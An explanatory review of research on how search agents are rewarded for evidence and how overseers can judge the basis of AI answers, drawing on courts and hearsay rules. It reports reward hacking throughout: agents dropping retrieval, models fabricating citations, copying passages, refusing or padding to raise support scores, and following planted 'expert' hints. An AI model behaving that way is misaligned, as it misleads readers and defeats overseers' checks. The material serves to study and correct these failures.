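Finding evidence is an important step for a search agent, and training can reward that step or only the final answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) gives examples of both. Search-R1's reward depends only on its final answer, while AutoRefine can earn a reward when its notes on the retrieved passages contain the right answer.

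Training on answers alone has not made citations more faithful, and it can also make an agent less likely to find evidence. In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that Search-R1's training improved accuracy on all seven of their question sets. But on one set, Bamboogle, the share of correct answers with retrieved evidence fell from 84.0 to 42.9 per cent.

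The training method explains how this can happen. The agent makes several attempts at each question, and the method compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Everything the agent wrote in an attempt then gets the same credit or blame. Suppose the agent makes five attempts to find when the bridge opened:

- Two attempts find the archive record and correctly answer "1931".
- One attempt finds the record but misreads it.
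- Two attempts find nothing and answer "1931" from memory.

Four of the five answers are right, so the average reward is 0.8. Each correct attempt is 0.2 above the average and the wrong one is 0.8 below it. These differences add up to −0.4 for the three attempts that found the record, which include the wrong one, and +0.4 for the two that relied on memory. Training on this group therefore favours relying on memory over finding the record.

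Liu and colleagues prove the general result. The total credit for attempts that found evidence is:

n × q(1 − q) × Δ/σ

Here *n* is the number of attempts, *q* is the share that found evidence and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Δ is the accuracy of attempts with evidence minus the accuracy of attempts without it. In the example, Δ is 67 − 100, or −33 percentage points. Dividing by σ changes the size of the credit but not its sign. If a model can answer well enough from memory, finding evidence earns little or no credit, even though the evidence would let a reader check the answer.

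The remedy adjusts the credit by at most 10 per cent. A search that finds evidence gets less blame if the agent later answers wrongly, and a correct answer without evidence gets slightly less credit if evidence was available. The table gives averages across the seven question sets.

| Model | Reward | Correct answers | Correct answers with retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Answers only | 37.4% | 76.9% |
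| Qwen2.5-3B | Adjusted for evidence | 43.1% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Answers only | 46.3% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Adjusted for evidence | 52.6% | 94.1% |

Correctness and support improved together, but the adjustment had to stay small. When the researchers raised its limit to between 15 and 50 per cent, depending on the setting they changed, the smaller model's accuracy could fall back to about its level with the answers-only reward.

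This experiment counts a retrieved passage as evidence if it contains the words of the correct answer. But a passage might mention 1931, say, for an unrelated reason, and the agent might still have answered from memory. The results therefore measure support only loosely, and don't show where the agent got its answers. Because the method uses the answer key to recognise evidence, it can supplement a correctness score but can't replace one.

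In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried rewarding only the use of evidence. They first examined 256 answers from a Tencent search assistant that had all passed a correctness check. About a third cited several pages that traced back to the same original source. Another 12.5 per cent ignored a conflict between sources.

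They then trained a model with a reward for citing independent sources and handling conflicts properly. The documents stayed the same, and the model learned only to write better answers from them. A separate AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 7. The average score rose from 2.8 to 4.2, and the share of answers scoring 5 or more rose from 19 to 40 per cent.

This shows that a model can learn to use evidence better without an answer key, but not that its answers become more accurate. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that task performance improved, and they say their score should be used alongside a correctness check. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) combines the two by giving extra credit for well-cited reasoning only when the final answer is right. A careful answer that is wrong because the record is mistaken earns no extra credit, but again this works only where there is an answer key.

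### Citations that please the scorer

The crudest way to reward support is to count citations, but a model can raise its score by inventing them. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose citations per answer rose from 0.06 to 0.61 under a reward that encouraged them. Some looked like garbled versions of real cases, such as "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles *Bowers v. Hardwick*. But the program that extracted the names sometimes shortened them, so an odd name doesn't prove that the model invented a case.

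Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of the same behaviour in ordinary models. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models at different stages of training. A third of the questions had no correct citation, so any citation a model gave for them was false.

Base models, which have only learned to predict text, fabricated citations at a rate of 4.8 per cent. After further training turned them into assistants, the rate was 56.7 per cent. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the assistants but not in the base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had less effect, so length alone does not explain the increase.

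A simple scorer that looked only at surface features of the citations preferred the assistants' answers 86 per cent of the time, mainly because they cited more. This fits the idea that models learn to fabricate because evaluators reward answers that look well sourced. But assistants also learn to follow instructions, and a model asked for sources it doesn't have may invent them to comply. Fabrication also didn't rise most on the questions where Naboulsi had predicted it would. Naboulsi's verdict on the idea is "possibly, but not proven". To settle it, a researcher would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes.

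A scorer that opened each source would reject invented citations. But *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) showed that models can also game a scorer that reads the sources. The researchers rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that the supplied passages supported. They also tried adding two common safeguards, a limit on how far the model could drift from its original behaviour and a penalty for copying.

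| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected facts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Support reward with a limit on drift | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Support reward with a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Rewarding the model only for support produced nearly perfect support scores but much worse answers. The model learned to copy a short piece of a passage and stop. With a penalty for copying, it refused most questions or wrote sentences that needed no evidence, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

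A simple equation explains why copying pays. If ρ is the share of sentences that the model copies, its reward is:

reward = a + ρ(c − a)

Here *a* is the share of the model's own sentences that are supported, and *c* is the share of copied sentences that are supported. Copied sentences are nearly always supported, so *c* is larger than *a*, and the reward rises with each sentence the model copies instead of writing its own.

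Pham and colleagues fixed this by scoring one sentence at a time. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it in its own words, it adds information that wasn't in the question, and the passages support it. Across four models and five sets of questions, training with this score typically reduced the rate of unsupported sentences by 38 per cent, counting only sentences the models wrote themselves. It also led them to write 46 per cent more supported sentences. Two AI judges rated the full answers about as good as those from before training.

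Copying is sometimes appropriate, though. If someone asks when a bridge opened, the best answer may be a direct quotation from the archive record, and the copied words are fairly good evidence that the model used the record. A rule that gives no credit for quotation suits long explanations better than questions about dates or the wording of a law.

A model can also pad its answer with true statements that don't address the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found this weakness in FactGRPO, a method that rewards supported claims. An irrelevant claim earned the same reward as a relevant one. A model asked for an engineer's biography could therefore raise its score by adding well-known facts about bridges.

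### True answers from memory

A strict support rule gives no credit for a correct date that a model produces from memory but can't find in a document. Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions and finds good evidence for 700 of them. It could answer the other 300 from memory and get 240 right. If it has learned to answer only with evidence, it will avoid 60 wrong answers but also withhold 240 right ones. Withholding all 300 is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good.

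A doctor checking a drug dose may well want a model to withhold answers it remembers but can't support, while somebody doing a pub quiz won't. A penalty for errors can handle both cases by setting different confidence thresholds. If the unsupported answers are right 80 per cent of the time, the model should give them at a threshold of 0.75 and withhold them at 0.9. A strict support rule would reject them in both cases.

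Researchers have found less drastic ways to reward evidence. Liu and colleagues reduce the credit for a remembered answer only slightly, and only when the agent could have found supporting evidence. If their search of the document collection doesn't find the answer, they leave the attempt out of the training update. *Search-G1* (2026) rewards reliance on retrieved passages only when the current model couldn't answer without them, and it still rewards a direct answer that is good enough. In its main experiments, accuracy was competitive, answers depended more on the evidence, and the agents made fewer searches.

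If a model already knows when a famous bridge opened and the archive record is available, Liu and colleagues' method slightly favours finding the record, while *Search-G1* accepts the remembered date. Accepting the remembered date saves time if the reader only wants the date. But a reader who wants to check it needs the record, which is a reason to prefer searching even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

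### Well-supported answers from bad sources

A support score can also reward a false answer. The misled system's answer of "1913" gets full marks because it agrees with the mistaken archive record.

Rewarding support may even discourage a model from correcting such a mistake. Suppose the archive has the wrong date for 40 of 1,000 bridges, the model's memory is wrong about 50, and the two sets of errors are independent. Only the record will be right for about 48 bridges, and only the memory for about 38. A model that always follows the record gets 960 dates right, while one that could tell which source to trust each time would get about 998. A reward for correctness encourages the model to learn which source to trust, but a reward for agreeing with the record penalises it for each of the 38 corrections.

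Comparing support scores can also mislead an overseer. When Chaganti's model saw only 400 characters of each source, 45 per cent of its cited claims had support when it used its own search results and 37 per cent when it used the papers that human researchers had cited. Chaganti argues that the researchers' papers led the model to make harder claims, which the short extracts couldn't support. An overseer who compared only the support scores would have chosen the system with the less relevant sources.

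Sometimes the source is only a sentence claiming that someone else knows the answer. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested four models with planted hints, such as "A subject expert chose option C", on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They counted how often a model switched from a correct first answer to a wrong one named in the hint.

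The models switched in 41.1 per cent of cases when the hint attributed the wrong answer to an expert, and in 12.5 per cent when the hint attributed it to most people. The expert hint had the largest effect on every model, from 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 66 per cent for Gemma 4. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could, so models using it might do better.

Deferring to an expert is often sensible. The models' accuracy was about 50 per cent when the extra sentence was irrelevant, 85 per cent when the expert was right and 30 per cent when the expert was wrong. If experts are right in a share *e* of cases, accuracy with the hint is about 85*e* + 30(1 − *e*). This exceeds 50 per cent when *e* is above about 36 per cent, assuming the questions experts get wrong are otherwise similar to those they get right. Most real experts would easily exceed that share. The problem is that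 the hint gave no name, no reasoning and no way to check that the expert existed.

A simple support score would miss this because "According to a subject expert, the answer is C" agrees with the prompt, much as Rosa's testimony agreed with what Karl told her. A provenance test would correctly find that the model took its answer from the hint, but neither would show whether the expert was worth believing.

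Some models followed a hint more often when its source was described as more reliable. Gemma switched to the hint's wrong answer in 1.3 per cent of cases when the source was described as right 20 per cent of the time, and in 58.6 per cent when the stated accuracy was 90 per cent. But Qwen3-32B switched in 26 to 28 per cent of cases whether the stated accuracy was 20, 50 or 90 per cent.

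## Should a poor basis exclude an answer, lower its weight or only be disclosed?

An overseer who suspects that an answer has a poor basis can exclude it, give it less weight, tell the reader where it came from, or ask for a second source. Courts use the first two options. An American judge would usually keep Rosa's second-hand account of the crash from the jury, while an English judge in a civil case would hear it and perhaps give it less weight. All four options take effort, so they are worthwhile only if there is a good argument for scoring the basis at all.

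### The argument for scoring the basis

The argument runs as follows:

1. Overseers often can't check whether an answer is true.
2. They can check its basis more easily.
3. Answers with a good basis are more likely to be true, even on new questions.
4. Scoring the basis does not weaken that connection.
5. Overseers should therefore score the basis when they can't check the truth.

Most people who ask a question can't check the answer, but a company that handles a million answers can pay experts to check a random thousand. It can then compare the accuracy of different systems without knowing the basis of any answer. However, checking the sample doesn't identify which of the unchecked answers are wrong, and the results are a poor guide to accuracy on other kinds of questions. Knowing the basis of each answer could help with both problems.

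How easily an overseer can check an answer's basis depends on what the overseer wants to know. *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (2023), an early argument for citations in AI answers, claims that they let people verify generated text easily. This is plausible for checking whether a source supports a claim, because a reader only has to compare the claim with a passage. But even scholars make mistakes about support. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites a review of 15 studies that put the rate of quotation errors in scholarly papers at 14.5 per cent. Most were major errors, in which the source failed to support the claim, contradicted it or was unrelated to it.

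Provenance is harder to check because checking it requires a second run with altered documents or access to the model's internals. But ruling out a claimed basis can be easy. *PathAnchor* (2026), a system for answering scientific questions, uses a program to compare every citation with the records that the agent opened. If the check fails, the agent cited something it did not read, though an agent that passes may still have answered from memory.

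An answer with a poor basis is more likely to be false, but it can still be true. In *PRIME*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) tested AI agents on 480 tasks that involved checking public records, such as deciding whether a report of a software vulnerability was ready for investigation. A model that used no tools gave conclusions the records did not support on 42.1 per cent of the tasks. An adapted version of another system, HESP, reached its conclusion on 11.7 per cent of the tasks before completing the required checks, but none of its conclusions was false, so rejecting those early conclusions would have removed only true ones.

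An overseer also has to learn how reliable each kind of basis is. To know that an archive is right 96 per cent of the time, for example, someone has to compare some of its records with better evidence. Scoring the basis can therefore reduce how many answers need to be checked for truth, but it can't eliminate those checks.

The claim that scoring leaves the link intact is the weakest part of the argument, because models can learn to raise their support scores by copying passages or adding citations. Defenders can fairly reply that correctness scores also distort behaviour, by rewarding guesses. One precaution is to train on some measures and keep others for testing. Altered-document tests are better kept for testing, because a model rewarded for answering "1940" whenever the record gives 1940 may also learn to repeat a clerk's mistakes.

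### Four rules and six answers

Suppose an overseer can see each system's answer, its citation and any document it received, but can't run the system again. In earlier checks, archive records were right 96 per cent of the time, unsourced web pages 80 per cent, answers from memory 95 per cent and guesses 2 per cent. When a system received no document, the overseer can't tell whether it remembered the answer or guessed. If half of these answers are guesses, 48.5 per cent of them are right.

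The overseer could adopt one of four rules:

- Under a gate, they reject any answer that no document backs.
- Under a discount, they weight each answer by how often answers with the same visible source are right.
- Under a label, they pass on every answer with a note of its visible source.
- Under a corroboration rule, they accept an answer only if a second, independent source agrees. Here that source is a newspaper report of the opening, which correctly gives 1931.

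| System and answer | Gate | Discount | Label | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, 1931 | Accepts | 96% | "Archive record" | Accepts |
| Recalling, 1931 | Rejects a true answer | 48.5%, too low | "No document" | Accepts |
| Late-citing, 1931 | Accepts | 96% | "Archive record", but the date came from memory | Accepts |
| Repeating, 1931 | Accepts, unless the page must name its source | 80% | "Unsourced web page" | Accepts |
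| Guessing, 1931 | Rejects a lucky answer | 48.5%, too high | "No document" | Accepts |
| Misled, 1913 | Accepts a false answer | 96% | "Archive record" | Rejects |

On these six answers, the gate does worse than accepting everything, because it rejects two true answers and lets the false one through. The gate looks better over many questions. If the recalling and guessing systems each answer 100, it blocks 103 false answers and 97 true ones. An overseer who could tell the two systems apart could reject just the guesses, which would block 98 false answers and 2 true ones.

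The discount avoids these outright losses. The weight it gives the misled system isn't a mistake, since four in every hundred archive records are wrong and this is one of them. But a weight is useful only to someone who can rely on an answer to a greater or lesser degree. A printer who must either put the date in a guidebook or leave it out needs a cut-off, so for the printer the discount works like a gate.

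A post-rationalised citation needn't count against a single answer. If the late-citing system cites the record only when it matches the system's memory, and errors in the two are independent, its cited dates will be right more than 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the reading system. The advantage disappears if the system learned the date from a copy of the same record.

Requiring corroboration is the only rule that catches the clerk's mistake. It also accepts the guess, but only because the newspaper supports the date, and it would stop nearly all wrong guesses. US law similarly requires a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same act for a treason conviction. Many small bridges have only one surviving record, however, so the overseer would have to reject even a careful reading of it.

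### What readers do with citations

A label disclosing a poor basis leaves the decision to the reader, who will probably not open the source. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary above the search results, they clicked on one of its sources in about 1 per cent of visits. The researchers collected the pages the following month and counted only the first three sources, so they may have missed some clicks.

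People open more sources in experiments, but still not many. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), hover and click rates for references stayed below 25 per cent for every chatbot. Most participants were satisfied with the answers anyway.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI answers about public issues to a representative sample of 4,927 Americans. References made people trust the answers more, and the increase was about the same when the links were broken or invented.

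In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions, and some of the answers came with random citations taken from other people's questions. Random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Participants hovered over the citations to check them for only 193 of 1,976 answers. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. Checking therefore seems to remove the undeserved trust, but too few answers were checked to be sure.

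Training a model on readers' preferences may also reward it for irrelevant citations. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from people choosing between two AI answers. In a smaller sample, they used a language model to judge whether each citation supported its claim. Irrelevant citations correlated with winning votes almost as strongly (coefficient 0.273) as supporting ones did (0.285). This doesn't show that the citations caused people to prefer those answers, since answers with more citations may have been better in other ways.

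Other experiments show that sources can help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with an AI's answers. Adding sources to bare answers raised agreement with the right ones from 67.2 to 73.4 per cent and lowered agreement with the wrong ones from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent. Even with sources, people still agreed with more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

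In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect when they showed people how a chatbot had calculated each figure. Ninety participants rated claims about visitors to a shopping website on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the ten claims were wrong.

| What participants saw with the claim | Average rating of correct claims | Average rating of incorrect claims |
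|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Program code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| The steps and results behind the claim | 2.79 | −2.17 |

But in the last condition, the display also marked the wrong claims and the conflicting evidence in red. The experiment shows that people respond to an accurate warning with evidence attached, but not that they would have found the errors from the steps alone. An ordinary overseer's warnings would sometimes be wrong, and frequent false warnings can do more harm than good.

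The form of the evidence also affects how long an answer takes to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check an AI's answers about science articles. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. Participants received the full article, three relevant passages, or another AI's explanation of the answer. They took about 46 seconds per answer with the article, 33 with the passages and 25 with the explanation.

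Overall accuracy was similar, at 81 to 86 per cent. But the reported averages imply that people accepted about 60 per cent of the wrong answers when they read an explanation, compared with 26 per cent with the article and 19 per cent with the passages. A label should therefore quote the archive record instead of arguing that 1931 is correct.

General warnings are a poor substitute for specific ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed this research and found that reminders that AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail and explicit statements that no data supported an answer looked more promising. A label such as "No document gives this date" is therefore probably better than "AI can make mistakes".

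### Systems that require evidence first

Khosravi and Huo built a gate that also tells the agent what to do next. In their example, a company accepts a vulnerability report if it has a description and one of two further sets of evidence:

- a severity rating and an advisory reviewed by a curator; or
- a reference to a published advisory and a link to it.

A program fixes these requirements before the agent starts, so the agent can't relax them after a failed check. It then records the result of each check and blocks any conclusion that the results don't justify. If the curator's review is missing, the program directs the agent to look for the published advisory. It can also run the remaining checks itself if the agent stops early.

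The table gives results for an agent running on Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly old open model. The score rewards stronger conclusions if the records support them, and the highest possible average was 59.2.

| Set-up | Unsupported conclusions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the requirements and its results | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| Gate only | 0% | 30.1 |
| Gate that suggests further checks | 0% | 45.5 |
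| Gate that also runs the remaining checks | 0% | 59.2 |

Just blocking bad conclusions made the agent less useful, because the agent stopped before it had enough evidence for stronger conclusions. Blocking became worthwhile when it led the agent to check more.

The benchmark used the gate's own requirements to define a supported conclusion, which makes the zeros less impressive. The gate made mistakes when Khosravi and Huo used requirements that a model had written from a US regulation on clinical trials. With the remaining checks switched on, it gave a stronger conclusion than an independent tracker supported for 3.2 per cent of the 600 trials tested. In a larger set of trials, 55 of 70 such errors involved a type of deadline extension that the model had left out of the requirements.

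When a language model had to judge written evidence, the gate let through false conclusions on 4.6 per cent of tasks. Requiring corroboration from a second judgement reduced this to 0.8 per cent and lowered the average score only slightly, from 57.5 to 55.1. A second judgement can catch a misreading, but not an error in the document itself.

Several other systems delay or refer an action when evidence is missing. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) sends such an action for review and rejects it only if a rule forbids it. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) postpones the action and tells the agent what evidence it still needs. *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) has the agent ask first if the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, and blocks the action if the evidence contradicts it. Under this approach, an agent that only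 remembers the bridge's date could suggest that date for a draft, but it would need the archive record before ordering a bronze plaque.

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) want evaluators to examine the process behind AI answers. They would test whether a system's conclusions change with the evidence and whether it withholds an answer when it should. They would also require disclosure of whether a claim is supported or conjectural. Their case rests partly on the view that language models can't suspend judgement, which is too strong, since Bronder's model twice replied that the answer was not established. The tests would still be useful, because a model that can decline to answer may often fail to do so.

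### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

Courts and AI overseers both have to judge claims without knowing the correct answer. Nance's argument about incentives also applies well to AI. Rejecting a date an agent gives from memory can lead it to look for the archive record, just as excluding Rosa's account can lead the van's driver to call Karl as a witness.

A language model is more like an expert than an eyewitness. Its information about when a bridge opened, for example, comes from what other people wrote, so a strict rule requiring personal knowledge would exclude almost all its answers about the world. The questions courts ask about an expert's data and methods are more suitable. However, an expert can usually explain how she reached her opinion, while a model's account of its sources may be wrong.

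The personal knowledge rule fits better when an agent describes its own actions, as in "I ran the tests". *EIO-Agents* (2026) separates evidence that can "witness" what an agent did, such as a tool call paired with its result, from evidence of what someone told it, such as a user's message. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's claim to have verified something from a record of the verification. An overseer can insist on first-hand evidence for such claims without losing much, because the computer can log each action as it happens.

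An overseer can also rerun a model with different evidence, but a court cannot send Karl back to the junction and change the light. If the overseer has the access to the running program that Roth proposes, the lack of cross-examination is a weaker objection to a model's answer than to hearsay. The objection still applies for a reader who has only one answer and cannot rerun the model.

Overseers of AI answers also have far more cases to judge than a court does. A jury may spend days deciding whether a car ran a red light. If a reviewer needs 33 seconds to compare an answer with its passages, a million answers will take about 9,200 hours. Overseers therefore have to use automatic rules for most answers and accept some mistakes. With so many answers, though, they can measure how often each kind of basis leads to a true answer, which a court can rarely do for a witness.

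Finally, developers train models on the scores the models' answers receive, so a score can change a model's behaviour on millions of later questions. A judge's ruling may influence how lawyers prepare their next witness, but it doesn't change how that witness thinks. A rule for scoring answers, whether good or bad, therefore has much larger effects than it would in court.

### Choosing a rule for the setting

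In mathematics, excluding answers that have a poor basis works very well if the model can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A program can then check every step, and the overseer can reject any answer without a valid proof. It doesn't matter whether the model found the proof by insight, memory or luck, because anyone can rely on the proof itself. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they wanted.

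In law, it is reasonable to exclude an answer whose citations haven't been verified, because lawyers have to show a court their authorities. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts have punished lawyers for filing invented citations, treating these as failures to verify rather than excusable errors by a tool. They also describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. An organisation therefore can't count on a warning label to protect it when its chatbot gives bad advice.

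In medicine, withholding an answer can be dangerous too. A model that recognises the signs of a stroke should tell the user to call an ambulance without first searching for a guideline. It could label that advice as unsourced, but recommend a drug dose only when it has a source. Good sources may not be enough to help members of the public, however. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues review, people using a language model identified the relevant condition less often than the model did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources.

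Open-ended research needs to allow claims that no source contains, because a rule that excluded them would reject new hypotheses. *PathAnchor* links claims about particular papers to evidence that the agent has opened, and puts any proposed connection between papers in a separate statement. The reader can then check the reported findings and treat the connection as a suggestion.

Checking those findings still takes time. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), peer reviewers saw AI as a possible way to check more citations but were reluctant to rely on its judgements. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) instead made the evidence easier for people to read by showing supporting and contradicting excerpts beside the answer. In a laboratory study, readers understood the sources more deeply with this design than with a standard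 one.

Personal advice is the hardest case for any of these rules. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a job to care for a parent. The model should be able to cite a source for the required notice period or the available benefits, but no document can settle the decision. A rule that excluded answers with a poor basis would block useful advice or encourage the model to attach citations that add nothing. Questions like this are not rare. Only 19.3 per cent of the prompts in *Search Arena* asked the model to look up a fact, and many of the others asked for analysis, recommendations or guidance.

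The basis of advice can still matter, often because of what the model has inferred about the user. In the experiments by Gema and colleagues, models' answers sometimes followed clues about a person's politics even though their reasoning contained no explicit decision to do so. Someone asking how to vote on a local issue would probably want to know if the recommendation came from her browsing history instead of the arguments. An overseer may have to remove the history and ask again to find out.
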